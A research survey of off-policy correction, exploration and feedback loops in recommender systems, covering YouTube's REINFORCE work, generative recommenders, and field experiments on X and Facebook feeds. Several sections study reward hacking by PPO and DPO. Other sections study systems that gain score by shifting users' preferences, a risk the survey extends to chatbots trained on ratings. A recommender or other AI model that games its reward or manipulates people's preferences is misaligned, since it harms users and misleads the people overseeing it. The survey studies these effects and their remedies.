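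The usual model of how users click may be wrong for newer page designs. Kang (2026), in *From Click Modeling to Offline and Off-Policy Evaluation in Carousel Recommendation*, describes an eye-tracking study of 87 people choosing films from swipeable rows like those on Netflix. The study put the rows in random order, yet among films that people had looked at, the chance of a click still varied with the row's position. This contradicts the position-based model, in which position affects only whether a user examines an item. A method for evaluating new policies on such pages from logged clicks is still at the planning stage.

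## YouTube's recommender: learning from another recommender's choices

*Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes how YouTube used importance weights to train a recommender, whereas Bing's engineers had used them mainly to evaluate changes. The YouTube recommender is a candidate generator that picks a shortlist from millions of videos. A separate ranking model then scores the shortlists from several such generators and determines what appears on the homepage or beside the video that someone is watching. The training log came from many recommenders, including earlier versions of the same model and others that chose videos in very different ways. The team could not control all of them.

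### How clicks teach repetition

Suppose two videos are each watched by one in ten of the people who are shown them. Earlier recommenders showed the first to 900 people and the second to 100, so the log contains 90 views of the first and 10 of the second. A model trained to predict which video was watched will give the first a probability of 90%. The log is accurate, but the 9:1 ratio comes entirely from how often the earlier recommenders showed each video. If the new model shows the videos with these probabilities, the next log will have the same ratio, and retraining will not correct it.

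Chen and colleagues trained their system with REINFORCE, an algorithm for learning from rewards. For each logged choice, it moves the policy's parameters in the direction

R · ∇ log π(a | x),

where R is the reward that followed and ∇ log π(a | x) is the direction that makes choice a more probable in context x. The algorithm assumes that the policy in training made the logged choices itself. If a logging policy π₀ made them, uncorrected training settles on probabilities proportional to r(a) · π₀(a), the reward of each item times how often the old policy chose it.

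The team simulated this with ten items, whose rewards rose from 1 for item 1 to 10 for item 10. The logging policy chose item 1 most often (10 times in 55) and item 10 least often (once in 55). By the formula, the uncorrected policy chooses items 5 and 6 about 14% of the time each and item 10 less than 5% of the time. Its average reward is 5.5, the same as picking at random. Training with importance weights found the best policy, which always chooses item 10.

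### From watch history to weighted update

The YouTube model reads a user's history one event at a time and condenses it into a list of numbers, s. Each video a has its own list, v_a, and the policy is

π(a | x) = exp(s · v_a / T) / Σ_b exp(s · v_b / T),

where the sum runs over all videos. The temperature T is normally 1, and a higher value spreads the probability more evenly. Since summing over millions of videos is slow, the team used a sample of them in training and a fast search for the best matches when serving users. The reward reflected what users did over the next 4 to 10 hours, and a video that nobody clicked earned zero.

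The correction multiplies each update by π(a | x) / π₀(a | x), the same importance weight used at Bing. In the example with two videos, dividing by π₀ turns 90 views into 90/0.9 = 100 and 10 views into 10/0.1 = 100, so the first video no longer has an advantage from being recommended more often.

An exact correction would also have to account for the user's later visits, because a different policy would have led to different histories. It would multiply the ratios for many successive choices. If the new policy were twice as likely as the old one to make each of ten choices, the weight would be 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Chen and colleagues kept only the ratio for the current choice, which adds a small bias but greatly reduces noise. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) builds on their method but multiplies the ratios over several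 steps of a session.

Unlike Bing, which had drawn its own random numbers, YouTube did not have the probabilities behind its logged choices, and some of its recommenders made no random choices at all. The team trained a second output of the network to estimate π₀ by predicting which video the mixture of recommenders would show a given user. If one recommender always shows such users video A and another always shows them video B, the estimate approximates how often they get each. This makes the weights computable, but it is weaker than real randomisation because a recommender may have acted on information that the user state s leaves out, and that information can still be a confounder.

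Finally, the team capped the weights at c = e³, or about 20. Unlike Bing's clipping, which set large weights to zero, the cap reduces them to about 20, so a rarely shown video still contributes to training.

### Correcting for a page of videos

A policy that maximises the reward of a single choice will put all its probability on the best video, but a YouTube page has room for many. Chen and colleagues treated the page as K independent draws from π, with duplicates removed. A video then appears with probability

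α = 1 − (1 − π)^K.

Training should raise the reward from videos that appear on the page, so α replaces π in the update. By the chain rule, this multiplies the earlier weighted update by

dα/dπ = K(1 − π)^(K−1).

For K = 16, the multiplier has these values:

| Probability π of the video in one draw | Chance that it appears on the page | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.6% | 15.8 |
| 0.01 | 15% | 13.8 |
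| 0.1 | 81% | 3.3 |
| 0.17 | 95% | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 99.998% | 0.0005 |

When a good video has a tiny probability, training now raises it almost 16 times as strongly as before. This effect is much weaker once the probability reaches 0.1, because the video already appears on four pages out of five. At 0.5, further successes of that video have almost no effect on its probability, which leaves room for other videos to gain.

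A second simulation had one item with a reward of 10, one with 9 and eight with 1, and the task was to recommend two. The standard correction put nearly all the probability on the best item, so the policy hardly distinguished the second-best item from the poor ones. With the top-K correction (K = 2), the second-best item kept a substantial share of the probability. Chen and colleagues give no numbers for this, but *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) estimates a split of about 0.6 to 0.4 from their chart.

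The derivation assumes that a user interacts with at most one video per page and that a video's value does not depend on the other videos on the page. Two nearly identical videos can therefore both score well, so the correction does not guarantee a varied page.

### What changed for viewers

The team tested each part in live A/B tests. Their main measure was the time that users spent watching videos.

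| Change | Watch time | Videos viewed |
|---|---|---|
| Sample from the policy instead of always taking the top videos | No significant change | – |
| Add data from such sampling to the training log | +0.07% | – |
| Add importance weights | No significant change | +0.53% |
| Add the top-K correction, K = 16 | +0.85% | −0.16% |
| Use K = 1 instead of 16 | −0.66% | – |
| Use K = 2 instead of 16 | −0.35% | – |
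| Use K = 8 instead of 16 | +0.15% | – |
| Raise the cap on weights from e³ to e⁵ | −0.52% | – |

Importance weights nearly tripled the share of nominations from outside the old model's favourites, as the first simulation would suggest, but watch time did not measurably change. People viewed more videos, which Chen and colleagues interpret as a sign that they were enjoying themselves more. That seems doubtful, since people also view more videos when they abandon them sooner, and the top-K correction, the most successful change, slightly reduced the number of videos viewed.

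The gains cannot be added up, because each improved system became the baseline for the next test. The test groups were small, so almost all the training data still came from the control system. The tests therefore show how well a model learns from another recommender's choices, but not what happens once the log consists of its own choices.

### When the old and new policies diverge

Raising the cap on the weights from about 20 to about 148 reduced watch time by more than half the amount that the top-K correction had added. Without a tight cap, a single lucky view of a rarely shown video can count as hundreds of views. The update then raises the video's probability, which raises its weight again.

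The problem is worst when rewards are rare. In *Supervised Advantage Actor-Critic for Recommender Systems* (2021), importance weights improved click predictions, as scored by a measure that also corrected for the old policy, but did not improve purchase predictions. The paper attributes the high variance of the weights to the small number of purchases. Google's *Breaking the Loop* (2026), which compares ways of getting newer music onto the YouTube Music homepage, left importance weighting out of its live tests because training was unstable. Subtracting a suitable constant from all rewards can reduce the noise without adding bias, and *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models* (2025) derives a formula for the best constant.

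Another option is to keep the new policy close to the old one. Robotics researchers often limit each change to a policy and collect new data before the next. Chen and colleagues found that adding a penalty for distance from the logging policy gave no gain beyond capping. They also argued that small changes do not suit YouTube, where videos and tastes change quickly and feedback takes time to collect. Liang and Vlassis (2022), in *Local Policy Improvement for Recommender Systems*, defend staying close to the logging policy and propose improving on it locally, without importance weights. Such a policy avoids the largest errors but keeps more of the old recommender's omissions.

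### Paying for exploration

A recommender can fill gaps in the log by sometimes showing videos for which its predictions are uncertain. Chen and colleagues retrieved a large set of likely videos, kept the most probable few, and sampled the remaining places from the rest of the set. They ruled out choosing at random from the whole catalogue because it would probably have produced inappropriate recommendations.

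To test whether sampling videos produced better training data, they split users into groups of 90%, 5% and 5%, and sampled only for the last group. One model was trained on the first two groups and the other on the first and third, so both had the same amount of data. The second model gained the 0.07% in the table, which is small, but came from exploration on only 5% of users.

An ordinary A/B test misses another possible benefit of exploration, because if exploration helps a new video find its audience, the video also becomes available to users in the control group. To avoid this, Su, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, split the videos as well as the users, so that, for example, 5% of users received recommendations from their own 5% of videos. The control group had the normal recommender, while the other group's recommender reserved some places for new or little-watched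 videos. The researchers, who worked at Google, identify the platform only as one of the largest for short videos.

Exploration found future hits as well as minor successes. Su and colleagues counted how many videos reached various numbers of positive interactions after their special treatment had ended. Within a week, 119% more videos passed 100 interactions in the exploration group, and 59% more passed 1,000. Over three months, 48% more passed 10,000 interactions, 51% more passed 1 million and 54% more passed 10 million.

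To connect this with users' satisfaction, the researchers ran another test that hid a random share of all videos from each user for four weeks. The number of satisfied daily users, as predicted by a model of survey answers, fell as the share of hidden videos grew, and the loss increased over time. This is indirect evidence that a larger stock of videos is valuable, because hiding established videos may have a different effect from adding new ones. Su and colleagues also acknowledge that the benefit may level off.

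They also tested a more selective method that explores according to the ranking model's uncertainty. The model describes each pairing of user and video by a list of numbers, φ. The method estimates the variance of its score as

σ² · φᵀ Σ⁻¹ φ,

where Σ adds up φφᵀ over the log (plus a tiny constant for stability), and σ² sets the amount of exploration. If φ were a single number, this would be σ²φ² divided by the sum of φ² over the log, so the variance shrinks as data accumulate. The system then draws each video's score at random from a normal distribution with this variance, centred on the model's usual score. A new video with an uncertain score will sometimes come out on top. In a six-week test, this raised positive interactions with new videos by roughly 1% to 3%, depending on their age, and also increased the number of satisfied daily users.

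In a separate three-month test, the researchers trained one model on data from a system that explored and another on data from a system that did not, then served both without exploration. Users were more satisfied with the first model, and its lead kept growing. *Breaking the Loop* ran each of its main tests for two weeks, which would have been too short to observe this growth. Pinterest's *PinEqualizer* (2026) uses a long-term control group that receives no content created after the start of the experiment. It randomly removes an equal amount of content from everyone else, so that a larger catalogue alone cannot explain a difference between the groups.

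Exploration can still fail if the rest of the system handles new items badly. *From Waste to Discovery* (Fan, Meng and colleagues, 2026) reports that simply boosting unfamiliar content on the shopping platform Taobao produced no significant gain in discovery, because the ranking models systematically overrated items they had little information about. The paper's alternative reuses candidates that had scored highly but never reached the user. It raised the number of newly discovered categories by 3.5% and completed video views by 2.6%, while total video views did not change significantly. *Item Level Exploration Traffic Allocation in Large-scale Recommendation Systems* (Wang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) describes another selective approach, in which Google gives new items a share of impressions according to their predicted chance of becoming popular.

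### Candidates that the log never contained

A new candidate generator like YouTube's may propose items that the old one never did, and engineers want to evaluate it before showing those items to users. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) propose two estimates for this case at Amazon in *Off-Policy Evaluation of Candidate Generators in Two-Stage Recommender Systems*. We can try both on the earlier website example, where ad A got 45 clicks from 900 page views and ad B got 8 from 100. For an even split between B and the new ad C, ordinary reweighting gave a click rate of 4%.

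The first estimate restricts the new policy to items in the log. The policy would then always show B, so B's weight is 1/0.1 = 10 and the estimated click rate is 8%. The second estimate groups similar items and uses the old items in each group to represent the new ones. If C most resembles A, then A receives C's probability and has a weight of 0.5/0.9, while B has a weight of 0.5/0.1. The weighted clicks are 25 + 40 = 65, or 6.5% of 1,000 page views. Engineers can also combine either method with a click model, as they can with ordinary reweighting.

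Wang, Shi and colleagues tested these combined versions on data from a fashion website with 80 items. They removed some items from the log, then estimated the value of a policy that could choose any of the 80. With 30% of the items left, the grouping method had about one-fiftieth the mean squared error of the standard combination of click model and reweighting, and less than one-sixth that of the first method. With half the items left, the two new methods had almost the same error.

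Strangely, the grouping method did better with 30% of the items than with 90%, so the results may depend heavily on which items remained. The site had also chosen its logged items uniformly at random, which makes the problem much easier than YouTube's. Grouping makes up for missing evidence by assuming that users respond similarly to items in the same group. If they don't, the estimate can be badly wrong, and the only way to test the assumption is to show users the new items.

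### Recommenders that generate the next item

Some newer recommenders generate the next item as a language model generates a token, by assigning a probability to each possible next item given the items the user has chosen so far. Chidambaram, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robust Post-Training for Generative Recommenders* that training such a model to copy users' histories gives an accidental click or a click on a misleading headline as much weight as a film the user loved.

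They considered importance weights impractical here, because the logging policy is often too complicated to estimate and the weights too variable. Weighting each example by its reward r is simpler, but it leads back to r · π₀, the formula behind YouTube's first simulation. They instead weight each example by exp(r/λ), which leads to

π(a | x) ∝ π₀(a | x) · exp(r(x, a)/λ).

There is no need to estimate π₀, since items already appear in the log in proportion to it. In YouTube's simulation with ten items, λ = 1 would give an average reward of about 8.8, compared with 5.5 for weighting by r. A smaller λ gives more weight to high rewards but also magnifies chance errors in them, and a very large λ reproduces the old policy.

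Chidambaram and colleagues compared this with other ways of improving a model that copied histories. Two of these, PPO and DPO, are standard methods for tuning language models, and here both relied on a reward model that predicted users' ratings. The table gives the change in nDCG for the top ten recommendations, relative to the copying model, when the user's actual next item was rated at least 4.5.

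| Method | MovieLens 1M | MovieLens 20M | Amazon Books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight by r | +10.2% | +5.4% | +6.4% |
| Weight by exp(r/λ) | +12.3% | +9.1% | +8.5% |
| PPO | −76.8% | −33.6% | −71.3% |
| DPO | −93.0% | −88.8% | −97.6% |

On Netflix's own data, exponential weighting scored about twice as high as weighting by r, but the paper includes no comparison with the copying model on that data.

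The paper attributes the collapse of PPO and DPO to reward hacking, in which training exploits errors in the reward model. The evidence for this is good on Amazon Books, where DPO raised the reward model's average score by 13.5% while nDCG fell almost to zero. The reward model was also poor, with a higher squared error on all three public datasets than simply predicting each item's average rating. But on MovieLens 1M, DPO lowered the reward model's score as well as nDCG, so something else must have gone wrong there. The test also favours methods that stay close to the logged data, because it gives no credit for a good recommendation that the user never had a chance to choose.

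Chidambaram and colleagues prove that their method would never do worse than the logging policy if rewards contained no noise. With noise, their guarantee is too loose to be very useful. If ratings vary by half a star, it allows a loss of up to 4.9 stars on the smallest dataset (at 95% confidence), which is more than the gap between the worst and best ratings. The case for the method therefore depends on the experiments. Chidambaram and colleagues expect PPO and DPO to do better where a reward model can reliably judge items that users have not tried.

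These experiments used a fixed log, but *Don't Let Bandit Feedback Pull Continual LLM-Recommender Updates Off Target* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) studied a language model that recommends items and learns from the responses to its own recommendations. The researchers first tried a simple rule that rewarded the model for repeating recommendations that users had clicked and penalised it for repeating those they had not. Over successive updates, the model came to repeat almost 60% of the clicked recommendations and almost none of the others. But a user who does not click may not have noticed the item.

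Their own method starts from GRPO, an algorithm that samples a group of answers to the same prompt and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. It replaces one of 16 sampled recommendations with the one the user actually received, and gives that item an importance weight when calculating the group's average. Suppose the user clicked, and 3 of the other 15 recommendations repeat the clicked item. If a repeat gets a reward of 1 and anything else gets 0, the average of the 15 is 0.2, and a repeat is 2.0 standard deviations above it. Adding the recommendation the user received, with a weight of 1, raises the average to 0.25, and a repeat is then only 1.7 standard deviations above it. Training therefore pushes the model less strongly to copy past successes. When the user did not click, the method softens the penalty by adding a small reward for answers in which the model is confident.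 This remedy is questionable because a model can be confident in a wrong answer.

For offline tests, Kim and colleagues built artificial logs from Amazon and MovieLens histories. A model picked one of 200 items, and they recorded a positive response only if the user had actually chosen that item next. With one model and Amazon's CD data, three existing update methods put the right item first in 16% to 19% of cases, up from 9% without updates. But they put it in the top five in only 29% to 31% of cases, down from 33%. The new method improved both figures, to 20% and 38%. It was not the best method in every comparison, but it usually did better than not updating the model.

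The team, based at SK Telecom and the Korean university KAIST, then ran a live test from February to April 2026. The table gives the share of recommendations that users clicked.

| Recommender | February | March | April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most popular items | 3.06% | 3.47% | 3.30% |
| Conventional model, retrained periodically | 7.13% | 7.07% | 7.09% |
| Language model, standard GRPO updates | 3.63% | 4.53% | 4.20% |
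| Language model, new method | 7.23% | 7.48% | 7.62% |

Both language models began from the same design, so the large gap between them suggests that the way a recommender learns from its own log matters a great deal. The better language model's lead over the conventional model is much smaller and was not statistically significant in February. It was significant in March and April, but the calculation treated every impression as independent, even though one person could account for many. This makes chance differences look more certain than they are. The test also had no language model that stayed fixed for the three months, so it is hard to tell how much of the rise from 7.23% to 7.62% came from learning and how much from changes in users or the service. The conventional model's flat results make a general rise in clicking less likely.

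## Recommenders that change their users and their own future data

A recommender's click predictions can become more accurate because the model improves, or because its recommendations make its users easier to predict. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies when training favours the second. Auto-induced distributional shift, the paper's term for policy-induced shift, is any shift caused by an algorithm's own behaviour.

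A news site can change who its users are, which is covariate shift. If it promotes inflammatory articles, people with extreme views may visit more often while moderates leave. It can also change what its users want, which is concept drift. People who have already seen a false story tend to find it more believable, so they may become more interested in similar stories. Not all such shifts are harmful. For example, a collision warning is meant to make the driver brake, which prevents the collision it predicted.

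### Causing a shift and having an incentive to cause it

Every recommender influences its users, even one that picks items at random. A recommender has an incentive to influence them only if the resulting shift would improve its score. Suppose a video site's model predicts a click rate θ for videos on some topic, and the site shows more of these videos when θ is higher. Users become more interested in the topic as they see more of it, so the actual click rate is 2% + θ/2. If the model predicts 2%, the actual rate is 3%. After retraining, the model predicts 3% and the actual rate rises to 3.5%. Further rounds move both toward 4%, where the prediction and the click rate agree. In the theory of performative prediction, the model that predicts 4% is the stable model.

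A model that predicts 0% has a much lower error than the stable model, even though it underestimates the click rate, which is 2% when that model is in use. If y is 1 for a click and 0 for no click, the average of (y − θ)² is 0.02 for this model and 0.0384 for the stable one. The error is lower because people who hardly ever click are easy to predict.

Ordinary retraining will not find this second model, because on any existing log, predicting 0% gives a higher error than predicting the observed rate. Krueger and colleagues would describe the incentive as present but hidden from the learner. Engineers would reveal it if they ran several models on separate groups of users and kept the one with the lowest error after the users had reacted. Even then, a model might lack the capacity or the data to exploit it. The same problem can affect systems trained on human approval, such as chatbots trained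 on users' ratings, because a system can gain approval by changing what people approve of.

### Exposing the incentive with an outer training loop

Krueger and colleagues tested this with population-based training, a method for tuning settings such as the learning rate. An ordinary training algorithm, the inner loop, trains many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, an outer loop replaces the worst-scoring 20% of learners with copies of the best 20% and randomly adjusts all the learners' settings. Because the outer loop copies parameters as well as settings, it can select for behaviour that the inner loop would never favour.

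In the first of two small tests, a model predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so zero is the best prediction for each. But if its prediction for the first number exceeds 0.5, the second number will be exactly zero at the next step. If both numbers normally have a variance of 1, predicting zero for both gives an average squared error of 2 per step. Predicting slightly more than 0.5 for the first number adds about 0.25 to the error on that number but removes the error of 1 on the second, for a total of about 1.25.

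The second test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous choice.

| Previous choice | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more immediately but lowers the next round's reward by a full point. An agent that always defects averages −0.5 per round, compared with 0 for one that always cooperates. The researchers set the inner loop to optimize only the immediate reward, so an agent that learned as intended would defect.

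Learners almost never exploited the shift in either test without the outer loop, but often did with it, especially in large populations and with short intervals between rounds of copying. The outer loop scores each learner by its latest result, which depends partly on the learner's earlier actions, so learners that had made their own future task easier tended to survive.

This happened even when the outer loop acted after every step and optimized no further ahead than the inner loop. An agent that cooperates now probably cooperated last time too, which raises its current reward, so cooperation is associated with higher rewards. The agent's habit is a confounder because it affects both the present choice and, through the previous choice, the reward. To check this explanation, Krueger and colleagues tried Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the reward of each action, without an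 outer loop. In 10 of 30 runs, the agent learned to cooperate most of the time. These failures occurred only with a particular starting point, and without it the agent always learned to defect.

Context swapping, the proposed remedy, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step. If a learner gives up immediate reward, the later benefit goes to whichever learner arrives next, so the sacrifice gives the first learner no advantage over its competitors. In both tests, swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level seen without an outer loop, although cooperation still reached 20% in one setting with ten learners and copying at every step. Swapping also prevented all the Q-learning failures.

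### A simulated news site

Krueger and colleagues then built a crude simulation of a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. One user arrives at each step, and more loyal types arrive more often. The recommender predicts which type of article the user will click and puts one type at the top of the page. The user's type becomes more or less loyal depending on its interest in the top article, and its interest in that type of article always rises slightly.

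In one experiment, researchers trained 20 recommenders at a time, with and without an outer loop that copied the most accurate ones every ten steps. They repeated the experiment 20 times. With the outer loop, the recommenders became accurate sooner, the mix of users and their interests changed faster, and the interests changed more overall. After a few hundred steps, a single type of user typically made up almost the whole audience.

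The study also compared recommenders with the same accuracy, because more accurate ones might cause more change anyway. Above 60% accuracy, those trained with the outer loop caused more shift, while at low accuracy they caused less. This supports the idea that the outer loop exposed an incentive, but it does not isolate the effect, because a narrower audience also makes predictions more accurate. The result also depended on the site starting with a fairly even mix of users and on loyalty changing faster than interests.

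Context swapping made no significant difference to the shift under population-based training, and without that outer loop it mainly slowed learning. Krueger and colleagues think the method does not suit this environment, because each copy of the site develops a different audience and a learner that moves between copies faces a new task each time.

The simulation shows that a harmless-looking change to the training method can alter which shifts a system exploits, even when the performance measure stays the same. It does not measure how easily real people change, because the users' susceptibility was built in. Companies that compare versions of a recommender in A/B tests and keep the most engaging one are also running an outer loop. A longer test gives them more opportunity to select versions that changed their users.

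### Estimating preference shifts before launch

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) propose predicting how a recommender would change its users before deploying it. They are most concerned about reinforcement learning that maximises engagement over many steps, because it directly rewards changing users in ways that increase later engagement.

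One method represents a user's preferences at time t as a list of numbers u_t and an item as a list x, so that the item's value to the user is u_t · x. A log contains the items shown and the user's choices but not the preferences, so the method assumes that a user picks a displayed item with probability proportional to exp(β u_t · x), where a higher β means less random choices. Engineers train a neural network to estimate, from the user's history, preferences that would explain the next choice. To test a new policy, they let it recommend items to this simulated user, sample a choice, add it to the history and repeat. The new policy may produce histories unlike any in the log, so the forecast is more trustworthy if many different policies generated the logged data.

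Next, they need some standard for judging the forecast shifts. Carroll and colleagues use two reference points, the user's initial preferences, u₀, and the preferences the same user would have developed with a random recommender, u_t^rnd. They measure how valuable the items chosen under the new policy would be to a person with each of these preferences. Their penalised training maximises

u_t · x_t + u₀ · x_t + u_t^rnd · x_t

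where x_t is the chosen item. A policy scores well if its recommendations suit the user's current preferences and also the preferences they might otherwise have had.

In the simulation, preferences are directions on a circle, and users start near 130°. Users near 80° or 270° choose less randomly, which allows higher engagement. Users gradually adopt preferences that they expect the site to satisfy. The table gives the average total value of the chosen items according to each set of preferences.

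| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Preferences under random recommender | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-term, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-term, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-term recommender produced the most engagement, but its users ended up choosing items that would have had no value to them at the start. The penalty prevented this but reduced engagement by 30%, a reduction the paper describes as slight. The unpenalised short-term recommender had no incentive to plan a shift, but it also pushed users in the same direction, though less strongly.

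The researchers trained these policies on the true simulated users, which no company could do. When they trained and scored the long-term policies with the learned user model instead, its estimates correctly placed the penalised policy far above the unpenalised one. The estimated sum for the penalised policy was 15.15, close to the true 15.52. But the estimate for the unpenalised policy was 7.17 against a true 3.36, which made the more manipulative policy look much safer than it was.

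Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a setting in which reinforcement learning would manipulate preferences, and that real people's preferences depend on far more than what a site shows them. They also needed to know how preferences produce choices. Engineers can check whether a model of this process correctly predicts real users' choices, but they can never observe the users' preferences.

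### Which shifts are unwanted?

Someone who discovers jazz through a recommender may move away from both reference points and be glad of it, but a penalty would still count the change against the recommender. Carroll and colleagues do not want to keep people's tastes fixed, so they combine several measures and treat a large deviation as a reason to investigate. Ideally, they would compare users with people who had access to all content and full control over how their preferences developed, but nobody can collect such data. A random recommender is only a rough substitute. If half a site's videos promoted conspiracy theories, a random recommender would show users many of them, and the method would treat the resulting change in preferences as natural.

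Krueger and colleagues avoid part of this problem by trying to hide the incentive to change users, without giving the system an incentive to keep them as they are. People can still change their minds because of good arguments or evidence. But a system without an incentive to change users can still influence them, as the short-term recommender in Carroll's simulation does.

### Retraining and the loss of variety

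Retraining a recommender on clicks from its own recommendations can narrow what people see, even if their preferences never change and its objective doesn't reward changing them. Language models trained on text from earlier models have a similar problem.

In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) simulated this with 100 users with fixed preferences. Ten new items appeared in each round, and every user chose one item they had not chosen before. Users multiplied the enjoyment they expected from each item by n^(−0.8), where n was the item's position. They therefore had to expect 6.3 times as much enjoyment from the item in tenth place as from the item in first place to consider the two equal. One set of recommenders started after ten rounds and retrained in each of the next 90. Another set trained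 once, after 50 rounds, and ran for 50 more.

To measure homogenisation, the researchers divided the number of items that two users had both chosen by the number that at least one of them had chosen. If two users have each chosen 60 items and share 20, the result is 20/100 = 0.2. Users with similar tastes should overlap somewhat, so the researchers subtracted the overlap under an ideal recommender that knew everyone's true preferences.

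Chaney and colleagues found that after a single round of training, similar users became slightly more alike than under the ideal recommender, but the difference soon disappeared. With repeated retraining, every method except random recommendation made users more alike than the ideal, without a corresponding gain in enjoyment. Across the whole population, recommending the most popular items increased similarity the most, and matching items to users by their attributes increased it the least. Users who enjoyed their items less also tended to be more homogenised, so an average over all users could hide the harm to people with unusual tastes. The paper presents these effects only in charts.

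They also warn that public data from the film recommendation website MovieLens probably favour methods that rely on the choices of similar users, because the site itself recommends films that way. This is another reason for caution about the offline tests of generative recommenders, several of which used MovieLens.

### Correcting the loop

*Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (Krauth, Wang and Jordan, 2022) gives an example of how the feedback loop misleads a model. One person likes dramas and horror films, and another likes dramas and science fiction. If the site happens to recommend a drama to both, both rate it highly, and the site keeps recommending dramas and never learns that their tastes differ.

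The correction resembles importance weighting. It gives each rating a weight based on the inverse of the probability that the system would recommend that item to that user, given what it had inferred about users at the time. If the system never recommends the same film twice, the probability of a repeat is zero and has no inverse, so the method reuses the rating from when the system first recommended the film.

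Krauth and colleagues prove that the corrected training objective is unbiased under several assumptions. Past ratings may influence recommendations only through the preferences the system infers from them. Recommending an item to one person must not affect other people's ratings, or ratings of other items, at the same step. Every user-item pair must have overlap in at least one step. The rating a person would give an item must also stay the same over time. This assumption excludes the preference changes that Krueger and Carroll simulated, although Krauth and colleagues suggest extending the method with a model of how tastes change.

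In a simulation with 3,000 users and 1,000 items, the correction reduced the mean squared error of predicted ratings from 2.00 to 1.82, while the best earlier correction tested reduced it to 1.90. In two other simulations, the corrected recommender was more accurate than an uncorrected one but usually less accurate than a model trained on data from randomly chosen items. Exploration provides such data but makes recommendations somewhat worse for users.

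The results for homogenisation only partly fit Chaney and colleagues' account. In a simulation based on MovieLens, learning from its own recommendations made the recommender homogenise users more, and the correction reduced this. But in a version of Chaney's own environment, a model that learned from its own recommendations homogenised users less than the same model trained on random items, and the correction increased homogenisation, so the feedback loop cannot have been the cause there. Krauth and colleagues suspect that the type of model and the amount of data sometimes matter more than the feedback loop. Many recommenders summarise each person in a few numbers, which can make people seem more alike than they are, wherever the data come from.

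Krauth's comparison is the better test of the feedback loop because it changes only the source of the training data. Chaney and colleagues compared their recommenders with an ideal one that made no errors, so any weakness in their models could contribute to the difference between them.

### Evidence from real platforms

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and co-author of Carroll's paper, argued in the book *Human Compatible* that algorithms that maximise clicks change people's preferences to make them more predictable. zdgroff (2021) called this a bold and surprising claim and asked for evidence in an online forum post, *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* A year later, Carroll and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence occurs in practice. A direct test would compare recommenders trained for short-term and long-term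 engagement and measure whether their users became more predictable. The large field experiments published since then test the more basic question of whether changing a feed changes its users at all.

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to its algorithmic or chronological feed and paid them to use it for about seven weeks in 2023. About a quarter of the participants had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the researchers could measure the effects of switching the algorithm on as well as off. The table gives these effects in standard deviations.

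| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | +0.14 | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Conservative views on policy and current events | +0.12 | +0.02 (not significant) |
| Partisanship and hostility between parties | 0.00 (not significant) | 0.00 (not significant) |
| Dissatisfaction with life | +0.03 (not significant) | +0.01 (not significant) |

An effect of 0.12 standard deviations would move a person at the median to about the 55th percentile. People who switched to the algorithmic feed were 5.5 percentage points more likely to consider the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president positively. Their party allegiance did not change.

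The asymmetry probably arose because the algorithm affected whom people followed. It showed more posts from political activists and fewer from news organisations. Among participants who shared their account names, 11.7% of those who switched it on followed at least one conservative account in the researchers' data, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Posts from followed accounts continue to appear after a user switches the algorithm off, so a temporary recommendation policy can leave a lasting change in the inputs to the next one.

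However, the two groups had chosen their original feeds and may have differed in ways the researchers did not measure, although adjusting for age, education and other known characteristics did not remove the asymmetry. The study also covered only one platform in one summer, and X could have changed its algorithm during that time.

Earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram, during the 2020 US election, replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one. This changed the political content people saw and reduced their use of the platforms, but the experiments found no effect on political attitudes. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes two related experiments. In one, removing reshared posts from Facebook feeds reduced people's exposure to political news, particularly from unreliable sources, and lowered their political knowledge, but did not change polarisation.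 The other greatly reduced the like-minded political content that more than 20,000 users saw, and also had no effect on polarisation. Gauthier and colleagues point out that switching off an algorithm may have no effect if its earlier influence persists. Their own results support this for X, but nobody has tested switching the algorithm on at Facebook or Instagram.

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) describes two experiments in which 1,256 people used X for ten days with a browser extension that reranked their feeds. The extension moved posts expressing hostility between parties or anti-democratic attitudes up or down in the feed. This changed the gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other one by about 2 degrees on a 100-degree scale.

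In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a longer experiment with 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X. A browser extension gave each person either the normal feeds or one of five alternatives for up to six months around the 2024 US election. Some alternatives promoted constructive posts or posts likely to appeal to both parties, and one added news from reliable sources. Taken together, the alternatives reduced polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations, enough to move a person from the 50th to about the 49th percentile. The gap in warmth between the parties shrank by 1.5 degrees, whereas nationally it has grown by an average of 0.6 degrees a year over recent decades.

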